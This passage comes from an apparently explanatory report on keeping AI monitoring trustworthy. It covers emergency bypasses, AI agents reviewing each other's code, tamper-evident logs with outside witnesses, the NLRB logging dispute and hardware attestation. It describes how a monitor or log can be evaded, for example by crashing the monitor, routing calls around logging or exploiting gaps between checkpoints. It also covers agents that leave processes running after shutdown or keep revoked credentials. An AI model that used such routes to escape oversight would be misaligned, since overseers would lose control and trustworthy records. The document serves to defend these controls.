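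The power to dismiss holders matters as much as the power to appoint them. If the chief executive can remove an outside holder and name a replacement, they can undo the division as soon as that holder disagrees with them. Changes to the list of holders should need approval from a quorum of existing holders, just as changes to Google's deployment policy need the same review as other code. Fixed terms would also help, since a holder who expects to be replaced next month may be reluctant to refuse.

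### Emergency access

Every arrangement that requires more than one person's approval needs an override, because waiting can do harm. NIST's AC-3(10) allows an audited override of access controls under conditions the organisation defines beforehand, such as a threat to human life. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is needed to protect the public.

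At Google, a developer can set an emergency flag to deploy code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the team that owns the service and a central security team. Engineers can also use the flag to deploy if the authorisation check fails. The daily check covers programs started this way, so it keeps alerting the owners to any emergency deployment that nobody has cleaned up. Google calls the procedure a last resort but doesn't report how often engineers use it.

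A rogue engineer can abuse emergency access because it provides both a working bypass and an excuse to use it. The engineer might invent an outage or cause one, for instance by crashing the monitor and then routing traffic around it to "restore service". An exemption granted in a real emergency can also remain afterwards because nobody removes it. If the invented company bypasses the monitor for two hours, about 833,000 calls go unscored and it misses ten alerts, rising to 300 alerts if the bypass lasts a 60-hour weekend.

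Abuse of the emergency procedure is harder to spot when its use is routine, and a higher quorum makes it more routine. If the company sent all thirty weekly changes to the five key holders and required four approvals, about 2.4 changes a week would be stuck for lack of approvers. If it required three, about one a month would be stuck. A security team can properly investigate one emergency a month. If there are ten, most of them because somebody was on holiday, the team will soon stop investigating them.

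The company could reduce these risks by making every bypass expire after two hours and sending the notice to someone outside the engineer's chain of command. It could also score the logged calls once the monitor is back. Someone other than the person who used the access should decide whether the emergency was real. Tightening the controls in an emergency needs fewer conditions than loosening them, because tightening them by mistake disrupts some service but leaves no calls unmonitored.

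### When AI agents write the code and review it

Two-person control depends on whether the second person can notice what the first one missed. That is less certain when AI agents write a company's software, which may include the software that monitors them. Carlucci and colleagues (2026) analysed this situation using three hazard-analysis methods designed for complex systems, in which accidents can happen without any single part failing. They define loss of control over these agents as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm.

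In the modeled company, an engineer gives a task to a coding agent, which writes the code and an explanation of it. An AI reviewer and automated tests check the change, and a human reviewer decides whether to merge it into the company's shared code. A separate monitor reads the record of the agent's session. The analysis finds ways each of these checks could depend on the others, although they look independent.

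The AI reviewer is one language model checking another's work, and both models may have the same blind spots, as may the monitor. The analysis doesn't assume that the author and reviewer are the same model, but a company that uses its best model for everything could end up with a second reviewer that is another copy of the author. If the two copies had separate accounts, the records would show that nobody had approved their own change. But the chance that both miss a flaw could be far higher than the product of their individual error rates.

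The human reviewer is less independent than the procedure implies, because the agent's explanation arrives with the code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of working out what the code does. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. A company could hide the explanation until the reviewer has written down what the change does, at least for code in the oversight infrastructure. This would take longer, and someone would have to test whether it helps.

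Oversight can also come too late. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and the review of any alert, by which time a human reviewer may already have merged the code. The analysis proposes slowing the agents down or holding back their output whenever they outpace the oversight. A compulsory one-hour wait for changes to the monitor itself would have little downside.

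Over several months, the agents' code, tests and documentation also become the standard reviewers use to judge new work. If an agent consistently treats some security check as unnecessary, its tests may not cover that check, and later changes that omit it will still pass.

Approving each change separately doesn't stop changes from accumulating either. Two honest reviewers could approve twenty exemptions over a year, each for a good reason and each for a customer with 0.5% of the traffic, and a tenth of all calls would go unmonitored. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of such exemptions, but somebody must also have the authority to remove them.

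Like control drift, these hazards are deductions from public documents. The method behind several of them assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. A language model generated about 250 failure scenarios for the analysis, and a separate instance sorted them into general types. The authors checked the scenarios, but they warn that using the models may have skewed what they considered, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list.

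In several of the scenarios, someone tries to switch an agent off. The agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops, or it may hold a login issued before the company withdrew the agent's permissions. Some shutdown methods need the agent's cooperation. So when the invented company tests its pause, it should check what is still running a few minutes later and whether the agent's old credentials still work.

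## Keeping logs that their operator cannot secretly rewrite

Many of the checks described so far, such as scoring old calls again after a bypass, work only if the log is intact. NIST's controls protect a log by limiting who can write to it, but a company's leaders can lift those limits. The operator of a tamper-evident log can still alter it, but anyone who kept a small piece of data from before the alteration can prove that it happened.

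### Hashes, chains and trees

The fingerprint of a model's weights, described earlier, is a hash. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. But the hash of a whole log file changes every time an entry is added, even if nobody touches the old entries.

A hash chain makes changes to a log harder to hide by using each entry's hash to compute the next one. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes such a chain for software that sits between AI agents and their tools, blocks unauthorised actions and records each decision. Each entry's hash is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, rᵢ is the new record, and ‖ joins the two end to end. If an engineer edits record 3, its stored hash no longer matches, and the engineer has to recalculate that hash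 and every later one to hide the change.

Deleting the newest entries leaves no such mismatch, because the shortened chain is still valid. *CATP* (2026), which evaluates a tool for authorising and auditing AI agents, tested this on a log of 600 entries. The tool's own check did not detect a cut to 550 entries or a cut to 350. An auditor who had separately kept a summary of the first 400 entries could detect the cut to 350, but not the cut to 550.

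A chain is also slow to check, since proving that it contains one particular record can mean going through every later one. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster. With eight records, the company first hashes each one to get h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

- h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78
- h12 and h34 give h1234, and h56 and h78 give h5678
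- h1234 and h5678 give a single hash, the root

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether record 3 is in the log. The company sends the record with an inclusion proof, which consists of h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If it matches the root the auditor already holds, the log contains record 3 exactly as shown. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records.

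Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The hypothetical company's 10 million daily records fall between 2²³ (8.4 million) and 2²⁴ (16.8 million), so a proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. A single tree for a year would hold 3.65 billion records, and a proof would need at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor noted the root at noon, when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The company sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor first checks that combining h1234 with h56 gives the noon root. The auditor then combines h56 with h78, combines the result with h1234, and checks that this gives the new root. If someone edited record 3 in the afternoon, h1234 would need one value to match the noon root and a different one to match the new root,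 so no proof could pass.

### Why the log needs a witness

All of this depends on somebody outside the company holding an old root. If every copy of the root stays inside, an operator can edit record 3, recalculate all the hashes that depend on it and present the result as the original. *CATP* measured about 20 microseconds per entry to recheck a chain and compute its root. At that speed, rechecking a full day of the invented company's records would take less than three and a half minutes, and rebuilding the log should take about as long.

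The operator can also keep two logs. The company could show an investigator a log that records an exemption it gave a customer in March, and show its auditor a log that omits the exemption. Each log has its own root and valid proofs, so the investigator and the auditor won't find a fault unless they compare roots. A signature from the company doesn't prevent this, because the company can sign both logs.

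A witness is an outside party that signs the state of a log so that the company cannot later rewrite it unnoticed. The company sends the witness each new root with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the last root it signed, and signs the new one only if the proof is valid. Readers refuse any root without the witness's signature. If the company rebuilds the log with altered entries, the new version won't be consistent with the root the witness signed earlier, so the witness won't sign it. The company also can't give some readers a second version, because an honest witness signs only one.

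Several witnesses are safer than one, but only if readers require enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers accept a root signed by three, two versions of the log need six signatures in total, so only one witness has to cheat by signing both. If readers require four signatures, the two versions need eight, and three witnesses have to cheat. As the previous section explained, requiring four of five key holders causes too many lock-outs, but an absent witness only delays a signature. As with key holders, the company's leaders shouldn't be able to replace the witnesses.

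An outside witness needs little data. In *CATP*, it came to 191 or 192 bytes, however long the log was. The witness sees only hashes, so it doesn't have to read anything confidential, but it also can't tell whether the entries are true.

Racioppi's design uses timestamps from an outside service, eventually one with special legal standing in the EU. A timestamp proves a root existed at a certain time, so an operator can't rebuild the log and pretend the new version is old. But an ordinary timestamping service doesn't compare a root with earlier ones, so it would stamp two conflicting versions.

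### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of tamper-evident logs protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. That certificate was discovered about seven weeks later, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. DigiNotar had kept many of its logs on the servers that the intruder broke into. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not prove that nothing had happened.

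Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper published its standard in 2013. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs, which are Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The major browsers reject certificates that don't come with enough of these promises, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Under this system, browsers would have rejected the false Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had submitted it to the public logs.

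A 2021 standard formally replaced the 2013 original, but few logs adopted it. Most have kept the 2013 design or moved to a newer format that uses static files to serve the same kind of tree.

Certificate Transparency is good at detecting a rewritten log, because independent monitors keep old roots and ask for consistency proofs. It is weaker against a log that shows different versions to different users. Browsers and monitors were meant to exchange the roots they had seen, but this never became common. Browsers instead require logs run by different operators to promise to include each certificate, so hiding a certificate takes more than one dishonest log. Some newer transparency systems, such as Sigsum, build in signatures from witnesses.

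Certificate Transparency has also had failures. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably a hardware error, corrupted an entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The entry no longer matched the log's signed root, and DigiCert had to stop using the log for new certificates. This was an accident, but tampering could have produced the same mismatch. A dishonest operator could therefore blame corruption to justify starting a fresh log. To guard against this, the invented company should store a second copy of the records elsewhere and have the witnesses sign the last good root before it opens a new log.

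In another case, the logs worked but nobody checked them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its alerts had not covered them. An AI company's log also needs people to check it, which is harder to arrange than for a list of certificates because customers' conversations are private and few people should be able to read them.

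### The gap between checkpoints

Witnesses can protect only what they have signed, so an operator can delete or rewrite new entries without a trace until the next signed root, or checkpoint, covers them. Racioppi concedes that *Mandato*'s log has this gap. He proposes shorter intervals between checkpoints or extra signatures and plans to measure the overhead, but the system is still under construction and he has no results yet.

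At the invented company, the interval makes a large difference:

| Time between checkpoints | Calls an operator could still hide | Alerts among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 million | 120 |
| 1 hour | 417,000 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 6,900 | 0.08 |
| 1 second | 116 | 0.001 |

With checkpoints the size of *CATP*'s, sending one every minute would take under 300 kilobytes a day, plus about a kilobyte each time for the consistency proof. *CATP*'s tool rechecks the entire chain for each checkpoint, which would take longer than a minute by the afternoon, so the company would have to update the tree as records arrive.

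The interval between checkpoints may be longer than planned. *CATP* notes that an outage extends the unprotected period, and its released tool prepares checkpoints but doesn't publish them on a schedule. An operator who wants more time to rewrite the log could cause an outage. The witness should therefore raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late and treat records from that period as less reliable, even if the log later looks complete.

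Some records justify closing the gap completely. The invented company could require a witness to sign the record of each change to the monitor's settings, routing or exemptions before the change takes effect. This would be impractical for 116 calls a second but easy for thirty changes a week. Engineers would need emergency access when the witnesses are unavailable.

### Records that never reach the log

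A Merkle tree can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an engineer routes a customer's calls around the logging program, the remaining records still form a valid tree, and every witness will sign it.

One remedy is for the gateway that receives customers' requests to number each call before routing it. Skipping the log for a customer with 5% of the traffic would then leave 500,000 missing numbers a day. If the logging program assigned the numbers instead, a call that bypassed the program would get no number and leave no gap. The gateway should also send its latest number to the witness, or an operator could renumber the remaining calls to close the gaps.

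*ClaimReceipt* (2026) tried a similar method in a test of AI agents. It committed to 15 test profiles for an agent with guardrails and one without, and obtained outside timestamps for the plan before issuing the first of 30 numbered tickets. All 30 were accounted for at the end, with 24 accepted and six rejected, so nobody could have secretly dropped a ticketed run because of its result. However, the roles had separate cryptographic keys but were not split between separate organisations, so a single organisation could have done extra runs without tickets.

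Racioppi tries to make bypassing the log impossible by having the tools accept connections only from the recording software. He plans to test this by crashing parts of the system and counting the actions that reach the tools without being recorded, and would treat even one as a defect. The invented company could have its model servers refuse any call that doesn't come through the gateway. An engineer who can change that rule could still get around it, so the rule should be one of the settings that need review.

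The company can also record the same events at two independent points. For example, it can extend the earlier comparison of calls billed with calls scored to include the number of calls logged. Business customers who store their own prompts and replies have a useful second copy, because the company can't edit it.

If somebody switches off logging, the gap will be obvious in a log of calls that receives 116 entries a second, but it may look normal in the log of changes to settings, which gets about thirty a week. If these arrive at random, around five days a year will pass without one. The usual solution is to write an empty entry at regular intervals, such as once a minute, so that a longer gap always means a fault. These entries should take the same route as real ones. If a separate program writes them directly to storage, they will keep arriving after someone has disconnected the part that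 records changes.

#### Truncated reads

Records can also be incomplete because a program stopped reading too soon. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an example from a register that checks whether public web pages have changed. The register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations. For 82 addresses, the program might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum, and for the other eight, the text exceeded that limit when the program decompressed it. The hash of a truncated page is correct for the part that was read, but it is not evidence about the whole page, even if a witness signs it.

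In the same measurements, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between observations kept the same number of bytes, so comparing file sizes alone would have missed almost every change.

These figures originally come from *Declared Scope, and a Graded Instrument* (2026), in which Joel Hillier of the verification firm Certisyn applies Ghanem and Al-Bander's auditing method to the firm's own register. Hillier also proposed the remedy, attaching a statement of scope to each record. Certisyn has a commercial interest in the problem because it claims ownership of material in a draft internet standard for such statements (Certisyn, 2026). The figures were drawn from web pages and do not measure how often AI companies truncate their logs.

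Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's statement, which has three parts:

- whether the observation finished
- which population of events the record comes from
- what the operator excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

If a record doesn't state what it covers, whether the export finished, and what it excludes, an auditor is allowed to conclude only what the record directly shows. At the invented company, a daily log might state that it covers all calls through the main gateway, that the export finished, and that it excludes 2,000 automated test calls. An outsider can then count the test calls. If the statement were false, it would at least be a specific, signed claim.

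A reader of logs can guard against truncation too. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (2026), a study of the betting site Polymarket, collected blockchain events through a provider that limits the size of each reply. Its method treats any reply that reaches the limit as possibly incomplete, splits the range in half and queries each half. It accepts an empty reply as evidence only if the provider confirms that the query succeeded. Suppose an auditor asks the invented company for an hour of records, about 417,000, and the export tool returns at most 100,000 rows. The first reply would leave out about three-quarters of the records. Three rounds of halving would give eight queries of about 52,000 rows each, all under the limit.

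### The dispute at the National Labor Relations Board

A dispute at the US National Labor Relations Board shows what can happen when new officials arrive with more power than the people who keep the logs. The board handles complaints about unfair labour practices and holds confidential information about workers, unions and companies. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked on its computer systems, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had entered those systems in early March and probably removed data.

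Berulis's sworn declaration is part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). According to Berulis, an assistant chief information officer said on a call that he had been told to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE. Berulis did not hear the instruction directly from DOGE. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes the request more broadly, as a demand that the system not log the DOGE team's activities. It cites internal communications as well as the disclosure.

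Berulis said that DOGE wanted accounts with more power than the chief information officer's. Such accounts can hide logs from other administrators, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, delete them. Staff had suggested existing auditor roles, which can't make changes, but this was not open to discussion. On about 5 March he found a network monitoring tool switched off and a large section of records missing. He later found other alerting systems off, and saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the case management system. He thought an insider had probably caused a breach, but said the missing logs made it impossible to prove which data had left. He acknowledged that the Board had lacked good tools for detecting insiders, so some of the evidence may never have existed.

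The Board's spokesman, Tim Bearese, rejected the account, telling NPR (2025) that DOGE had neither requested nor received access and that an internal investigation had found no breach. The White House said that the DOGE team had been "extremely public and transparent".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined a later period. It did not examine March, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the Board's inspector general. Board officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April 2025, six weeks after the visit that Berulis described. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), two people made up the Board's DOGE team from 16 April to 25 July. They requested access to seven personnel systems and received accounts for two, but never collected their laptops. GAO found no sign-ins to their network accounts.

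GAO also couldn't confirm how much access the two people had, because the Board had deleted their accounts on the personnel systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. The Board had kept the main network accounts needed to reach the other systems, and GAO checked the sign-in logs for those accounts. A WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the deletion to mean that the records of what DOGE had accessed were gone.

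There is no official finding about what happened in March 2025. The Board confirmed the inspector general's investigation in FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* in May 2025, and according to WIRED it was still open in July 2026. The Board has refused FedScoop's requests for documents because of the investigation. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) does list two relevant recommendations from August 2025 that the Board had not implemented by the end of March 2026. One was to log events as federal rules require, and the other was to review every privileged account each year.

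If the Board had sent hourly checkpoints of its logs to an outside body, investigators could tell whether someone had deleted the missing records later or nobody had written them. The checkpoints would also have protected the Board against a false accusation of deleting records. They would not have helped against an order to create accounts without any record. To detect that, the Board would have needed a second record that neither its own administrators nor DOGE could alter, perhaps at Microsoft, which hosted its cloud systems.

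### When an intact log doesn't settle the question

GAO's finding covers only particular accounts in a particular period, so it can't exclude a sign-in through an account that nobody had linked to DOGE. Berulis reported two powerful accounts of unknown origin. Even a complete and unaltered log of sign-ins doesn't show who was using each account.

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record of an AI agent's activity can establish a disputed fact only if it includes two things besides the events. One is a classification that connects the events to the category in dispute, such as "protected data". The other is the relation that the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came from or whether an authorisation was valid at the time. Automatic event logging, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, doesn't necessarily supply either.

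In one of his examples, an AI agent reads confidential documents about a company takeover, and another agent sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but it would be a breach if information from the documents ended up in the message. A log that lists only the two actions can't show whether that happened, so the record would also have to trace the message's contents back to their source.

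The invented company faces similar questions. Its log might show that a key holder approved a weaker monitor at 14:02. The approval was valid only if that person still held the post then, so the log also needs the history of appointments. Janssen also asks whether a human was able to intervene. An entry showing that a reviewer received an alert isn't enough to establish this, because the agent may have already finished or the reviewer may have had no authority to stop it. The company would have to record when the action became irreversible, who could have stopped it and how long that would have taken.

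Janssen supports his claim with four constructed cases, including these two types, but has not yet tested it on people. He plans to give one panel of experts a plain log, a second panel a log that also traces where information came from, and a third a log that adds classifications as well. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about how events relate, he accepts that his criterion is wrong or trivial. He also stresses that the extra information makes a record readable but does not ensure that it is accurate. If an operator classifies protected data as harmless, the witnesses will still sign the entry. They will also sign an entry stating that the approved monitor scored a call at a threshold of 0.8, even if a different program was running.

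## Proving which model, monitor and rules are running

After reviewers approve a monitor with a threshold of 0.8, an operator can run a different monitor, and customers probably wouldn't notice. A new owner could even leave the approved monitor's source code and audit report on the company's website while the servers ran a cheaper one. An operator can swap a model or a system prompt in the same way, so xAI's public page couldn't prove which prompt Grok was using.

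Publishing the source code doesn't prove that a service is running it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a phone or browser normally can't confirm that a cloud service is running an unmodified copy of that code.

### From source code to a running server

Five steps can connect the code that reviewers read to the server that handles a call. The first is a reproducible build. Servers run a program compiled from the source code, and compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files because the compiler inserts details such as the date. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same hash. Anyone who has the source code can then confirm that the program came from it. A monitor's source code might be available only to an auditor, since publishing the monitor's rules would help people evade them.

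The company then publishes the hash in a tamper-evident log that outside witnesses sign. The log gives the public a list of approved programs, but outsiders can't yet tell whether any server runs one of them.

A measured start-up records what a server loads. A small built-in program starts a larger one, which starts the operating system, which starts the monitor. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, and a security chip combines that hash with the value it already holds, as in a hash chain. Programs that load later can add to the value but can't reset it, so a tampered operating system can't hide that it loaded. The measurement should also include the weights, the system prompt and the monitor's settings, so that changing the monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a completely different final value. The value is still inside the server, so people outside can't yet use it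 to verify what is running.

Attestation lets outsiders check the value. The hardware signs it with a private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses the key into its newer AI chips during manufacture and never exposes it to software. Whoever requests the attestation also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer. A valid signature proves to anyone who trusts the manufacturer that a genuine chip loaded those programs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved values. An old list might still include a monitor with a known flaw.

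Finally, the customer's software (the client) has to act on the result. It checks the signature, looks for the value in the public log and refuses to send anything if the value isn't there. If it is, the client encrypts the data so that only the attested server can read it. The customer then knows that only a program in the log can read the data.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle. PCC uses all of these steps except the reproducible build. Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can see a request, and that the servers keep no data after they reply.

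Apple keeps a public log of the hashes of all code that runs on PCC servers. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches an entry in the log can read it. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands, so staff have to work without these tools even during an outage.

Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. However, Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, unless the related software update comes out sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

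In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the servers. They found that the devices used the published protocol. But Apple has released only part of the source code and its builds aren't reproducible, so researchers have to work out what the compiled programs do.

They also found that the live service differed from the published code. Each request carries two tokens that show the device is allowed to use PCC. The published server code checks the signature on one of them, but the live servers accepted that token with its signature blanked out. An attacker would still need the other token, so this didn't let anyone in, but it could weaken abuse protections that Apple may add later.

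Two servers with the same hash can behave differently if the hash doesn't cover settings that can change while a server is running. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services with such settings, according to a copy of its contents page on the tracking site ConductAtlas.

PCC gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but it mostly helps outsiders detect misuse by Apple's leaders rather than preventing it. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that attestation offers users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also writes the server software, runs the log and makes the devices that check it. If new leadership signed and logged a release that stored requests, the devices would accept it. Researchers would see a new entry in the log, and could discover the change once they had the program.

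In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's AI chips and Intel's processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident list of all the hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. This splits control over the hardware between companies, but Apple alone still approves the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

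### What AI companies offered by late 2026

PCC proves that a server does not keep requests. The same five steps would also work for proving that a monitor is present, which an AI company worried about misuse would want to do. Large companies have mostly used the technology for privacy. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Google and Meta also run systems that hide users' requests from the company hosting them.

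OpenAI announced a test of a similar service, Private Inference, on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service keeps business customers' prompts and replies encrypted inside attested hardware. Only a small group had access. OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, price or launch date, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

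OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion service that automatically checks for misuse by looking for suspicious patterns across a customer's calls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share the content. In Anthropic's comparable service, according to a customer quoted in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer keeps the logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. Both arrangements limit who can read the records, but keeping them with the customer doesn't prove which detector ran.

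*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, did not let customers request attested processing through their programming interfaces. Smaller firms did offer it for open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists several of these providers and supplies an attestation report and a signed receipt. But Phala's own traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter was only 648,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day in November.

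*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) is closer to what oversight needs. It runs an open-source program inside protected hardware, and the program includes a guardrail that checks an agent's behaviour. For each reply, the hardware signs the program's hash together with d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the reply. A user can then confirm that the published guardrail ran when the agent produced that reply, whereas a start-up attestation alone would show only that the server had loaded the guardrail.

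Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which the model's weights stay encrypted until a server proves which software it is running. A separate keyserver then releases the decryption key. Anthropic suggests that outside parties could run their own keyservers, and that the server that runs the model could first require a safety classifier's signature. It presented these as early research ideas and did not promise a product.

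#### What protected hardware costs

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid protected hardware if engineers configure it well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 chips with protection on and off. Protection made running a model about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with standard software. It made training on eight chips 10–13% slower.

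The chips calculate as fast with protection as without it, but encrypting the instructions and data sent to them takes time. Each instruction took about 12 millionths of a second longer to send. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions, the step took 4% longer.

If the invented company needs 1,000 chips without protection, it would need about 31 more at a 3% loss of speed and about 430 to 670 more at a 30–40% loss. These figures leave out attestation and start-up time, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but NVIDIA reports a similar best case of 98% of normal speed.

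### Updating the monitor at the invented company

Apple can leave the final check to the user's device because users want their own requests to stay private. But a customer who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to reject an unmonitored server, so someone who wants the monitoring to work has to control the check.

Suppose the company therefore keeps its weights encrypted, and an outside body runs the keyserver. The company combines the program that runs the model, the monitor, the threshold and the list of exempt accounts in one measured package. The package answers a call only after the monitor has scored it. The keyserver gives the decryption key only to servers whose attested package is on the public list. An update from version 12 to version 13 would go like this:

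1. One engineer proposes the change and another reviews it.
2. The company and an outside auditor each build the package from the source code and compare hashes.
3. Three of the five key holders, only two of whom the chief executive appointed, sign the hash.
4. The company adds the hash and signatures to the public log, and a witness signs the log's new root.
5. The servers restart in groups. Each one attests to version 13 and receives the key.

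The public sees a version number, a date, a hash and three signatures. Customers can tell that the monitor has changed, but not how. The auditor has the source code and can see, for example, that the threshold has risen from 0.8 to 0.9. If the auditor can't tell anyone, the signatures are much less useful, so the auditor's contract should specify whom to inform if the monitor becomes weaker.

Suppose management orders engineers to install an unsigned version with a threshold of 0.9. The engineers can start it, but its hash isn't on the list, so the keyserver withholds the key and the servers can't decrypt the weights. If management does this on every server, about 417,000 calls an hour fail. The outside body also receives a request from a server with an unlisted hash, which is evidence of what management tried to do.

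Management could also ask the key holders to approve the weaker monitor, but at least one outsider would have to agree. Or it could restart version 12, if that is still on the list. Keeping version 12 on the list for a week is sensible because version 13 may fail at night, but the key holders should remove version 12 immediately if it has a serious flaw.

Removing a version doesn't stop servers that are already running it. Attestation usually happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA, so a server that started last month may still hold the key. The company could make servers attest again every day and delete the key if they fail. A withdrawn monitor would then run for at most one more day.

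The update procedure can't stop management from running an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. To prevent this, the company would have to train and store the model on protected hardware as well, and accept the 10–13% loss in training speed. Even then, the outside body would have to make sure nobody at the company ever held a usable copy of the key.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shifts some of the trust from the AI company to the chip maker. A manufacturer that certified a false key could make any software look approved, and a government could order a manufacturer to do so. Relying on two manufacturers, as Apple does for some components, helps against one dishonest firm, but less against a state with power over both.

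Physical access to the servers is another risk. Researchers broke some kinds of protected hardware in 2025 and 2026, so a valid signature isn't conclusive proof of what is running. An operator who extracted a chip's signing key could attest to the approved monitor while running something else. An AI company that owns its data centre can give its engineers as much time with the machines as they need. Anthropic said in 2025 that its design would rely on its computing providers for physical security, which would at least leave the machines under another company's control.

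Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of a server. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the machines arrive. Apple also routes requests so that an attacker can't direct a particular user's requests to a compromised server. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), published with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the controls on preparing these servers for use. These measures make a large-scale attack harder, but they depend partly on Apple's own staff.

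Attestation also covers only the servers that somebody checks. If an engineer sends 5% of the traffic to an unprotected server, all the approved servers will still attest correctly. A client can also be fooled if the attestation isn't tied to its own connection. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a press release for a commercial service, notes that the client would then know only that a genuine protected machine exists somewhere on the network. Tying the attestation to the connection protects customers who check it, but it doesn't stop customers who are glad to avoid the monitor from using an unprotected server.

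If the approved servers signed a receipt for every reply, an outside body could find diverted calls by checking the receipts against the gateway's call numbers, just as it would find calls missing from the log.

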